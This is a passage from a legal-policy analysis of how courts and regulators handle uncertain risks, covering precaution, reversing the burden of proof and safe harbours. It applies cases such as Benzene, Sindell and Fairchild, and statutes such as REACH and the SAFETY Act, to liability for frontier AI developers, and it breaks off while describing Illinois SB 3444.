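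The court chose a milder remedy because the evidence was weak. Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the plant produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, and that the court did not think a danger that was neither imminent nor certain could justify the economic damage of an immediate shutdown. The company proposed to spend about $243 million on the change. The Minnesota Supreme Court later recorded that the eventual deadline for ending the dumping was April 1980. People in Duluth therefore faced the possibility of five more years of fibres in the lake.

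In the next important case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The law let the agency regulate fuel additives that "will endanger the public health". Lead is poisonous in high doses, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, paint and dust, so nobody could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rule down, reasoning that only past harm could convincingly prove future harm. Judge Skelly Wright dissented, and the Eighth Circuit drew on his dissent in *Reserve Mining*.

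A year later Wright wrote the opinion for the full D.C. Circuit, which upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). He reasoned that people can be in danger without ever suffering harm, so a law against endangering them must allow action before the harm occurs. The danger did not have to reach a fixed probability. A small chance of a grave harm could justify regulation as well as a large chance of a lesser one. The agency could rely on trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright also allowed the agency to consider the combined effect of lead from different sources. If diet and exhaust fumes each contributed 30 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, neither alone would be dangerous, but together they could cause poisoning.

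Later evidence supported the agency. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to go further with benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia in workers exposed to large amounts. In 1978 it lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It relied on a general policy for carcinogens instead of estimating how many workers the old limit was harming. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone demonstrated otherwise, and required the lowest level the industry could feasibly achieve.

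The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* decision. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He feared that the agency's policy would let it impose enormous costs on industry for little benefit, since thousands of workplace substances were suspected of causing cancer. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote, but because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance, according to the summary of his opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

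Stevens wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could rely on the best available evidence. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but said a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant. He left the agency to judge risks between those figures.

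OSHA could have used an estimate from industry witnesses, who testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of at most about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, fairly close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA rejected the calculation because it thought the data were too poor for any estimate.

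*Benzene* leaves more room for precaution than it first appears to. In the leaded gasoline case, the EPA had found "a significant risk of harm", which is almost exactly what Stevens later required. *Reserve Mining* would be harder to defend under his test, because nobody could say whether the risk from the water was nearer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. The test works best for dangers whose probability experts can at least roughly estimate. A hazard with no record is likely to fail it, however severe the possible harm.

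The delay left workers less protected from benzene. In *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* (1986), the D.C. Circuit called it "undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks", but OSHA did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

### How a precautionary duty is discharged

No one can prove that harm will never happen, so the law usually looks at conduct to decide whether a precautionary duty has been discharged. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, set out this approach in detail in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) explains that the opinion is not binding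 but gives authoritative guidance on existing law. The opinion concerns states, which in turn have to regulate the companies under their control.

The court distinguished obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A state discharges an obligation of conduct by using all the means at its disposal to achieve the aim, even if the aim is not achieved. An obligation of result requires a particular outcome, which can be the adoption of a policy. The court added that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" is not enough, because the policy must be capable of achieving its goal.

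The customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm is an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by exercising due diligence. The diligence required depends on the likelihood and gravity of the harm and on the state's resources. A state must have laws and enforce them, take account of international standards and use readily available technology to address a risk. It must also seek the scientific information it needs to assess the danger, unless it lacks the resources to do so. The court agreed with an international maritime tribunal that a state breaches the duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

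In 2010 the same court had held that due diligence also requires a state to assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may significantly harm a neighbouring country. The developer must then describe the danger and the alternatives before construction begins. However, international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so each state largely decides how thorough to be.

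Pollution laws often require the best available technology, which usually means the most effective controls an industry can obtain at a cost it can bear. A regulator can compare these controls without knowing how many people the pollution will kill. Some workplace rules are similar. In a 1981 case about a limit on cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that once OSHA has found a significant risk, it may require every feasible reduction without weighing the costs against the benefits. This departs from the Hand formula, which depends on that comparison.

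A standard based on available technology may permit a plant that is too dangerous even with the best equipment. The German Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a nearby farm had challenged the permit for a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology, and a lower court thought this too vague for such a dangerous reactor.

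The Constitutional Court upheld the law and compared three standards that a legislature might use. Courts can easily identify "generally recognized technical rules" by asking what most practitioners think, but these rules lag behind new developments. The "state of the art" is more current but harder to establish. The third standard, used in the Atomic Energy Act, went further by referring to scientific knowledge. If science showed that a precaution was necessary but engineers could not yet provide it, the authorities had to refuse the licence. In a negligence case like *Latimer*, by contrast, the claimant has to prove that a prudent company would have stopped.

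The court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the worse the consequences would be, but it did not demand absolute safety. Uncertainty beyond the limits of "practical reason" was a residual risk that all citizens had to bear. The judges set no numerical threshold. They left the authorities to assess the risk and keep adjusting the safety measures, because rigid rules could prevent improvements. The legislature also had to reconsider its original decision if circumstances changed.

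Germany finished the Kalkar reactor but never operated it, and abandoned the project in 1991. The wider decision to accept nuclear power lasted longer. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the government revived a nuclear phase-out plan that it had recently delayed (Kersten 2012). The disaster had changed how much residual risk politicians would accept, even though the German reactors were the same as before. The government scheduled the last closure for the end of 2022, and Kersten asked why the reactors should run for another decade if the danger was unacceptable. The last ones closed in April 2023.

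An agency can require monitoring when the evidence is too weak to justify a stricter measure. In *Benzene*, Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a limit and still require medical tests for workers exposed to lower levels, to check whether the limit was right. OSHA later took this approach in cottonseed mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the agency found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits. The medical experts had unanimously recommended checking the workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them. OSHA therefore needed less evidence to impose a duty to monitor workers' health than to impose a duty to reduce the dust.

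A precautionary measure should also be proportionate to the threat. In *Telstra*, Preston said that more serious and more uncertain threats call for greater precaution, but that the principle does not aim to remove every risk. An activity may be able to proceed in small steps, with its results monitored, and stop if they are bad. *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* both ended with gradual changes for the same reason. Proceeding in steps suits harms that build up slowly and give some warning, but it is much less useful against a sudden disaster that the first step could cause.

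### The duty to describe the worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires American federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking major actions. For several years, under regulations from 1978, an agency that could not obtain important information, because the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it, also had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

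In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Army Corps of Engineers had approved an oil port at Galveston, Texas, without analysing what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo in the bay. The Corps thought the analysis too speculative. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ordered the Corps to do it. The Corps could still approve the port, but it would have to tell the public what harm could result.

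Agencies complained that the rule had no stopping point, since an imaginative opponent could always think of something worse. The White House council that had issued the rule repealed it in 1986. The replacement rule still required agencies to discuss low-probability catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The European court drew a similar line in *Pfizer*. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act had never required a worst-case analysis. It added that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. In 2025 the council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 replacement, and left each agency to write its own procedures.

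The agencies' complaint was fair, but the repeal also removed a useful requirement. A worst-case analysis can be informative without a probability, because the size of a possible loss is often easier to estimate than its likelihood. The old rule applied when information was missing, but the 1986 rule required agencies to discuss a catastrophe only if there was credible evidence for it. Such evidence is scarcest for new technologies.

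### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the law forbids any step that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, it must also forbid regulation, which carries risks of its own. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. If a regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe, patients it would have saved may die. Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle therefore rules out every option, including doing nothing. In his view, it seems to give guidance only because people concentrate on some dangers, especially vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others.

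The aftermath of removing lead from petrol partly supports him. McGarity's *MTBE* describes how refiners adopted the additive MTBE as their main replacement for lead. MTBE reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. The law in *Ethyl* required the EPA to check, before it *prohibited* an additive, that a substitute would not be as dangerous. But as the D.C. Circuit pointed out, the lead rule only reduced the amount of lead, so on its face the requirement did not apply. McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. On that account, the mistake was failing to take the same care with lead's replacement as with lead.

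Sunstein's objection does not apply to weak precaution, because treating uncertainty as no excuse for inaction does not forbid anything. Sunstein accepts this weak form but considers it a truism. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a stronger form in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring consistency. A principle cannot recommend a precaution that it would also forbid when applied in the same way to the precaution's own side effects. Banning nuclear power because of a small chance of disaster fails this test if burning coal instead carries an equally plausible chance of disaster. Restricting lead passes if a safer additive is available. The test keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but someone still has to compare the original danger with the danger created by the precaution, and the two may be equally hard to estimate.

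Other replies confine strong precaution to catastrophes. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the $50 million example, the worst outcome is a $200 billion loss without the precaution and a $50 million cost with it, so the rule requires the precaution without using any probability. People who always followed maximin would never cross a road, so Gardiner limits it to cases where they have no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and they care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. The feared outcomes must also be realistic. Sunstein himself came to support a similar rule for some catastrophes.

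With these conditions, most of the objection no longer applies. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy for a technology like frontier AI, because its supporters expect it to cure diseases and would not consider that a minor benefit. Maximin is also little help if delay could lead to a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent.

The argument from irreversible harm depends instead on the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose a new chemical would bring $30 million of benefits but, if toxic, would also do $200 million of permanent damage. A one-year study would settle whether it is toxic, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $27 million. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

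| Chance that the chemical is toxic | Release now | Study first, then decide | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $28 million | $27 million | $0 |
| 5% | $20 million | $26 million | $0 |
| 30% | −$30 million | $19 million | $0 |

If the probability that the chemical is toxic is above about 1.7%, studying it first is better than releasing it now. A regulator who knew only that the probability was somewhere between 2% and 30% could not say whether release was better than a permanent ban, but would not need to, because delaying a year to study the chemical is better than either. This kind of precaution requires much less knowledge than the Hand formula does.

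The result depends on the study being conclusive. If a year of research would leave the experts as divided as before, the delay costs $3 million and gains nothing. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the regulator can make someone carry out the research in the meantime.

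## The case for reversing the burden of proof

The most direct way to make a company do that research is to give it the burden of proof, because it then loses if it has no evidence. The burden matters little when the evidence is good, but it decides the case when there is hardly any, as it did for the Maryland parents whose claim the same judge decided both ways. Moving the burden changes the result without any new evidence, and it also changes who has a reason to look for some.

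Lawmakers and judges have reversed the burden of proof on three questions: whether a product is safe enough to sell, whether a defendant was careless, and whether the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

### Safety: evidence before sale

The bluntest rule is Article 5 of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), which is headed "No data, no market". Where the law requires registration, a company may not make or sell a substance in the EU until it has registered it. The requirement generally applies to anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of the substance a year. The company files data on the substance's properties, uses and safe handling, and the required tests become more demanding as the tonnage rises.

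A company can register a substance without proving that it is safe. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not assess the quality of the data at that stage. Authorities that later want to restrict the substance must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The company bears a heavier burden for the most worrying substances, such as some carcinogens, once the EU has put them on a special list. It must then show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

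A "no data, no market" rule can work only as well as the checks on what companies file. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argues that the rule is not yet a reality. It wants stronger information requirements and complains that the agency withholds the names of companies that have not met their registration duties.

In the United States, a company must also wait for the EPA to make a finding on a new chemical before starting production. Before 2016, it could start if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. The company may go ahead without restrictions only if the agency finds, without considering costs, that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If there is too little information for a reasoned evaluation, the agency must issue an order that bans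 or limits the chemical, and it may require tests. If the agency misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

This reversal is partial. The company must hand over what it knows or can reasonably find out, but the law does not require a minimum set of tests, so EPA often relies on models that predict a chemical's effects. EPA considers both hazard and exposure in these decisions (EPA, 2017), so a toxic chemical may pass if hardly anyone will come into contact with it.

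The result also depends on which uses the evidence has to cover. The law includes reasonably foreseeable uses, but the environmental group EDF (2019) accused the agency of clearing chemicals after reviewing only the uses their makers intended. Reviewing only intended uses would be worse for a general-purpose AI model, since its developer never intended many of its most dangerous uses.

Medicines face the most demanding rule. Before 1962, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically if officials did not reject it in time, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Since then, companies have needed explicit approval and have had to show in controlled clinical trials that the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still accepts serious side effects if the benefits justify them, which is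 why it approves chemotherapy.

| System | What the company supplies | What lets it sell | What happens if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Data on properties, uses and safe handling | A complete registration | No manufacture or sale |
| US review of new chemicals | What it knows or can reasonably find out | A finding that unreasonable risk is unlikely, or an order that allows limited use | The agency bans or limits the chemical and may require tests |
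| US medicines approval | Safety tests and controlled clinical trials | Approval of the drug as safe and effective for its intended use | The agency refuses approval |

None of these systems requires proof of zero risk, because no number of tests could supply it. If a harm does not occur in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. For example, if 3,000 patients take a drug without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000.

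In *Sindell*, for example, the drug was DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it later developed a rare cancer that takes at least ten or twelve years to appear. The dissenting judge cited estimates that the cancer affected between 0.1% and 0.4% of these daughters. At the lower rate, researchers would have had to follow about 3,000 of them for more than a decade to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

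### Breach: making the defendant explain

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say why it fell, and the court held that he did not need to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

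Res ipsa loquitur usually only gets the claimant to a jury, which may infer carelessness but does not have to. It is especially useful when the defendant has all the information. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery and could not know which of the doctors or nurses was to blame. The Supreme Court of California let him sue them all and left it to them to explain what they had done.

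In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, once the prosecutor has shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that employers choose to run their businesses and know what precautions they took, and that the offence did not then carry a prison sentence.

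An employer can meet this burden by showing that the cost of a further precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. That is difficult if nobody can estimate the risk. In the $50 million example, a developer probably could not show this, so it would have to pay for the precaution or risk a conviction.

Ramakrishnan proposes a milder rule for civil claims about AI. If a model plainly malfunctions, he would treat the malfunction as enough evidence of carelessness to take the case to a jury, even if the claimant has no expert witness. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate tort if a person did it, and the other behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders. He thinks a chatbot that encourages its user to commit suicide would meet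 either definition.

Many American states already have such a rule for defective products, and the new European Directive presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. Ramakrishnan's rule would also apply when the developer had not sold or distributed the model. In a stronger version he describes, the jury must find for the claimant unless the developer proves it was not negligent.

One reason for the rule is that claimants may obtain a developer's records and still find nobody willing to interpret them in court. Former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, and Ramakrishnan thinks many of these founders probably still have a financial stake in their old employers. The groups also depend on the companies for access to models.

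Lawyers who can win without proving fault have less reason to uncover what happened inside the company. This is a drawback of the rule because bad publicity can deter companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make an injured person's claim harder for the public's benefit, and that lawyers will investigate anyway because evidence of bad conduct increases the award. In *Raine*, for example, the parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

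A harder problem is that *res ipsa loquitur* depends on knowing how often such accidents happen to careful people. Nobody has even a rough idea of that rate for chatbots, as people do for falling barrels. Suppose a carefully tested chatbot encourages suicide once in 100 million conversations, and a carelessly tested one does so ten times as often. Over a billion conversations each, the careful developer will have about 10 failures and the careless one about 100. Both could easily end up in court, and a jury that hears about a single conversation will have little basis for telling them apart. This weakens the case for inferring carelessness from one terrible conversation. It is also a good reason to make developers disclose their failure rates, since they are far better placed than claimants to count the failures.

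### Causation: when nobody can identify the culprit

Charles Summers was hunting quail in California in November 1945 when both his companions fired at a bird in his direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both men had been careless, but only one could have fired that pellet, and Summers could not prove which. If each was equally likely to have fired it, neither was more likely than not to have caused the injury, and under the ordinary rule both would have escaped liability. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for all of it.

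*Sindell* raised the same problem on a much larger scale. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and by the time Judith Sindell became ill, she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. Only five companies were involved in the appeal, so the one responsible might not have been in court. The judges therefore adapted the rule for claimants who sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that their mothers might have taken. Each maker would have to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the claimant's mother took.

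Suppose 1,000 women each have injuries worth $1 million, and companies with 90% of the market are in court.

| Company | Market share | Pays each woman | Pays in total | Would pay if every woman knew the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $500 million | $500 million (500 women) |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million | $250 million (250 women) |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $150 million | $150 million (150 women) |
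| Companies not in court | 10% | $0 | $0 | $100 million (100 women) |

Companies A, B and C each pay what they would have paid if every woman had identified the right maker, but to different people. Each woman receives $900,000. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that the women must bear the missing share, because charging it to the other companies would make them pay for more harm than they had caused.

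Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay a woman even though it had probably not made the drug that injured her. This is true of any single case. Dividing damages by market share is fair only across all the cases together, and only if the shares are reasonably accurate. The companies said nobody could work out the shares after so many years.

Britain's House of Lords faced a scientific version of the problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Arthur Fairchild had breathed asbestos dust at more than one workplace and died at 60 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not tell which workplace's dust had caused it. The Court of Appeal had rejected his widow's claim because she could not show, for any one firm, that he would probably have avoided the cancer without that firm's breach. The House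 of Lords allowed her appeal and those in two similar cases. It held that wrongfully and materially increasing the risk was enough, and did not, strictly speaking, make the firms disprove causation.

In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords tried to limit the effects of the special rule by making each employer pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can recover full damages from one employer. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to an employer whose factory dust had raised a worker's risk by only 18%. The chance that the dust had caused her illness was therefore about 15% (18 divided by 118), but the employer was liable for the whole loss.

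These rules would be hard to apply to a cyberattack thought to involve an unidentified AI model. Every DES pill contained the same drug, but AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful developer pay for a rival's carelessness. In *Fairchild*, the claimants could rule out any cause except asbestos at work, but a hacker may not have used AI.

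American judges take a more flexible approach that might help. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused the accident. Ramakrishnan uses this case to answer Weil's argument that victims will struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented their injuries. The victim would still have to show that the developer's model was involved in the injury.

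### Who should bear the doubt

The usual argument for reversing the burden is that the party that creates a danger also knows most about it. Creating the danger and knowing about it are separate reasons, and they do not always apply together. In *Sindell*, the court accepted that the drug companies were no better able than the claimant to identify the drug's maker, but it shifted the burden anyway, reasoning that careless companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim. A company that wants to sell a new chemical has done nothing wrong, so the case for making it supply evidence rests on its knowledge and its ability to do research.

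A defendant may also be responsible for the lack of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool, and nobody saw what happened. The hotel had not provided a lifeguard, as the law required. The California court made the hotel disprove causation because a lifeguard would have been a witness. AI developers can also affect what evidence exists. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can log how people use a model on its own servers, whereas an attack with a published model is harder to trace. If the claimant must prove causation, as is normal, a developer is therefore harder to hold liable when it chooses the riskier option of publishing the model. A court could use *Haft* to remove that advantage, at least if publishing the model was itself careless.

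Opponents of reversal point first to lost benefits, as Sunstein did when he objected to precaution. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a missing product would have helped. Richardson had a similar worry about liability and asked whether a drug company must now wait for "a generation of testing" before selling a useful medicine.

Testing requirements also favour large firms. A $10 million testing programme costs 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 50% for one that earns $20 million. Chemical regulators reduce this problem by requiring less of firms that make small quantities. REACH sets its requirements by tonnage, and the EPA has a lighter review for chemicals made in amounts of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how many people a chemical might harm, but company size is a much poorer guide for AI,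 since a small developer can publish a model that spreads around the world.

The most serious objection is that the law may require proof nobody can supply. In the $50 million example, a developer might have to prove that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 4,000. It would need about 12,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, by the same formula as for the drug trials. It cannot run even one trial of a model's worldwide release, and millions of laboratory tests are no substitute if the model behaves differently in ordinary use.

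### When neither side can estimate the risk

A rule that requires proof of a low probability of harm is in practice a ban when nobody can estimate that probability. A legislature may decide that a ban is right, but it should make that choice openly. Reversing the burden on safety works better if the company has to produce evidence it can obtain, such as the results of specified tests or access for outside examiners. The EPA's orders are a useful precedent because they can let a company proceed within limits while it gathers the missing information.

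The same is true of breach. A developer can explain which dangers it tested for, what it found and why it went ahead, even if it does not know how likely a catastrophe was. But if it must also prove that a further precaution was not worth its cost, it will lose whenever the estimates are too far apart to settle the question, and the result will be close to strict liability.

Uncertainty about the risk matters least when courts reverse the burden of proof on causation, because causation concerns what has already happened. The judges in *Summers* did not need to know how often hunters shoot each other, and market shares do not depend on how dangerous DES was. But this reversal is fair only because the claimant must first prove that the defendants were at fault or sold a defective product. If a court also reversed the burden on breach, a developer might have to pay for a cyberattack even though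 nobody had shown that the developer was careless or that the attackers had used its model.

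## The case for safe harbours: protection for following set practices

A company that bears the burden of proof may not know what evidence will satisfy a court. A safe harbour specifies in advance which practices earn protection. Some safe harbours define what the duty requires, so a company that follows the practices has discharged the duty. Others protect a company that follows the practices even if it was careless.

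### From evidence to immunity

Suppose an AI model causes $500 million of harm. Its developer followed every practice on an official list, but a jury would find it careless for leaving out a further safeguard. The table shows what the victims could recover under five designs, assuming the cap is $100 million.

| Design | Effect of following the list | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may take it into account | $500 million |
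| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes care until the victims prove otherwise | $500 million if they succeed |
| Affirmative defence | The claim fails if the developer proves that it followed the list | Nothing |
| Cap on damages | The developer pays no more than a fixed sum | $100 million |
| Immunity | The law bars the claim | Nothing |

The order is rough, since these victims would do better under the cap than against an affirmative defence. The difference between a complete defence and immunity is mostly procedural. A developer pleading the defence has to prove compliance, usually after handing over its records, while immunity may end the case before the victims see those records.

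The value of a presumption depends on how hard it is to rebut. Claimants in negligence already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care that disappears once they produce some evidence gives the developer almost nothing. Texas has a stronger presumption for products that meet a mandatory federal safety standard. To rebut it, the claimant must prove that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the government was setting the standard.

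### Why compliance is usually only evidence

American courts apply the weakest form of safe harbour unless a statute requires a stronger one. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more.

In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic reason why following set rules may not satisfy a duty of care. A train had killed a man at a crossing in Detroit, and the Court let the jury consider whether the crossing needed a flagman, although no law required one. It reasoned that neither legislators nor railway commissioners could settle in advance what ordinary care would require in every later case.

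A second reason is that companies often know more than their regulators. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld her award of damages. It noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers had better access to information about their drugs, especially as new risks emerged after approval.

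Congress can change the result. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient injured by a burst catheter lost because a federal statute bars states from adding to the federal safety requirements for medical devices that the agency has individually approved. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. Making compliance conclusive is easier to justify after a review that thorough than after a company has published a document about itself.

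### Ohio's defence for data security

Ohio's Data Protection Act (2018) gives businesses an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The Act names several frameworks, including those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and the International Organization for Standardization. Hospitals and banks can instead rely on the federal security rules that already bind them.

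Outside bodies therefore set the practices. When one of them revises its framework, businesses have a year to comply with the new version. Nobody certifies a business beforehand, so a court checks compliance only after a breach. A business that lets its programme lapse loses the defence and faces an ordinary negligence claim, but it is not automatically liable, because the Act expressly creates no minimum standard.

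The Act offers less certainty than a checklist would. A programme has to conform only "reasonably", and its proper scale depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data and the resources available. NIST's best-known framework also describes outcomes, and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. A judge may still have to decide what was reasonable, though the parties will have far fewer points to dispute.

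Connecticut adopted a milder version in 2021. A business that follows a recognised framework is safe from punitive damages but still has to compensate its victims.

### The SAFETY Act's limits on liability

After the attacks of September 2001, some companies hesitated to sell security technology because a single failure could bring claims larger than the company was worth. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which mentions unquantifiable risk more directly than most statutes do. When the Department of Homeland Security decides whether to protect a technology, it considers, among other criteria, whether the seller faces liability that is "extraordinarily large or extraordinarily unquantifiable".

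The Act has two levels of protection. If the department *designates* a technology, anyone suing over its performance in a terrorist attack must go to federal court and cannot recover punitive damages. The seller is liable for no more than the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and the department cannot require more than private insurers reasonably offer. If the department also *certifies* the technology, after reviewing whether it is safe and works as intended, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence. Claimants can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application.

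The seller proposes the technology and supplies the evidence, and the government checks it before granting protection. A designation lasts five to eight years and then needs renewal, although items sold before it expires stay protected. The designation ends early if the seller significantly changes the technology without approval. That condition would be awkward for AI developers, who may update a model many times in a year.

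The best-known attempt to use the Act followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the festival site and the hotel from which the gunman fired, sued more than a thousand victims in 2018 for a ruling that they could not claim against it, relying on the certification of a security contractor's services. But the Act applies only if the homeland security secretary has determined that the attack was an act of terrorism, and no secretary had done so. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million, before any court had decided the point. Even with a government-approved safe harbour, a company may not know whether it is protected until a court rules.

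### A standard that companies can know in advance

The case for giving AI developers similar protection starts from a weakness in negligence law. As *Raine* illustrates, it can take years to get a jury's view of what care required. Fathom, an organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, adds that jurors are not experts, and that the technology may have changed so much by the time of the verdict that other companies can learn nothing useful from the ruling about what to do next.

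Uncertainty about the odds makes this worse. In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution, the experts' estimates fell on both sides of the break-even point, so a developer could not predict whether a jury would require it. If a legislature listed the required precautions, the developer would know whether it had to pay for this one or could spend the money on something else. The legislature might choose wrongly, but it would make the choice openly and in advance.

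A safe harbour can also reward a company for looking for danger. Under ordinary liability rules, a developer that tests its model and finds a flaw has created evidence against itself. A Texas AI law passed in 2025 tries to remove this deterrent by giving companies a defence against state enforcement if they discover a violation through their own adversarial testing. Protection could also depend on publishing test results, reporting incidents or admitting outside examiners. A regulator can check each of these without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

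### Illinois SB 3444

The boldest recent proposal was SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. It would have protected companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

The protection covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same thresholds to impose strict liability.

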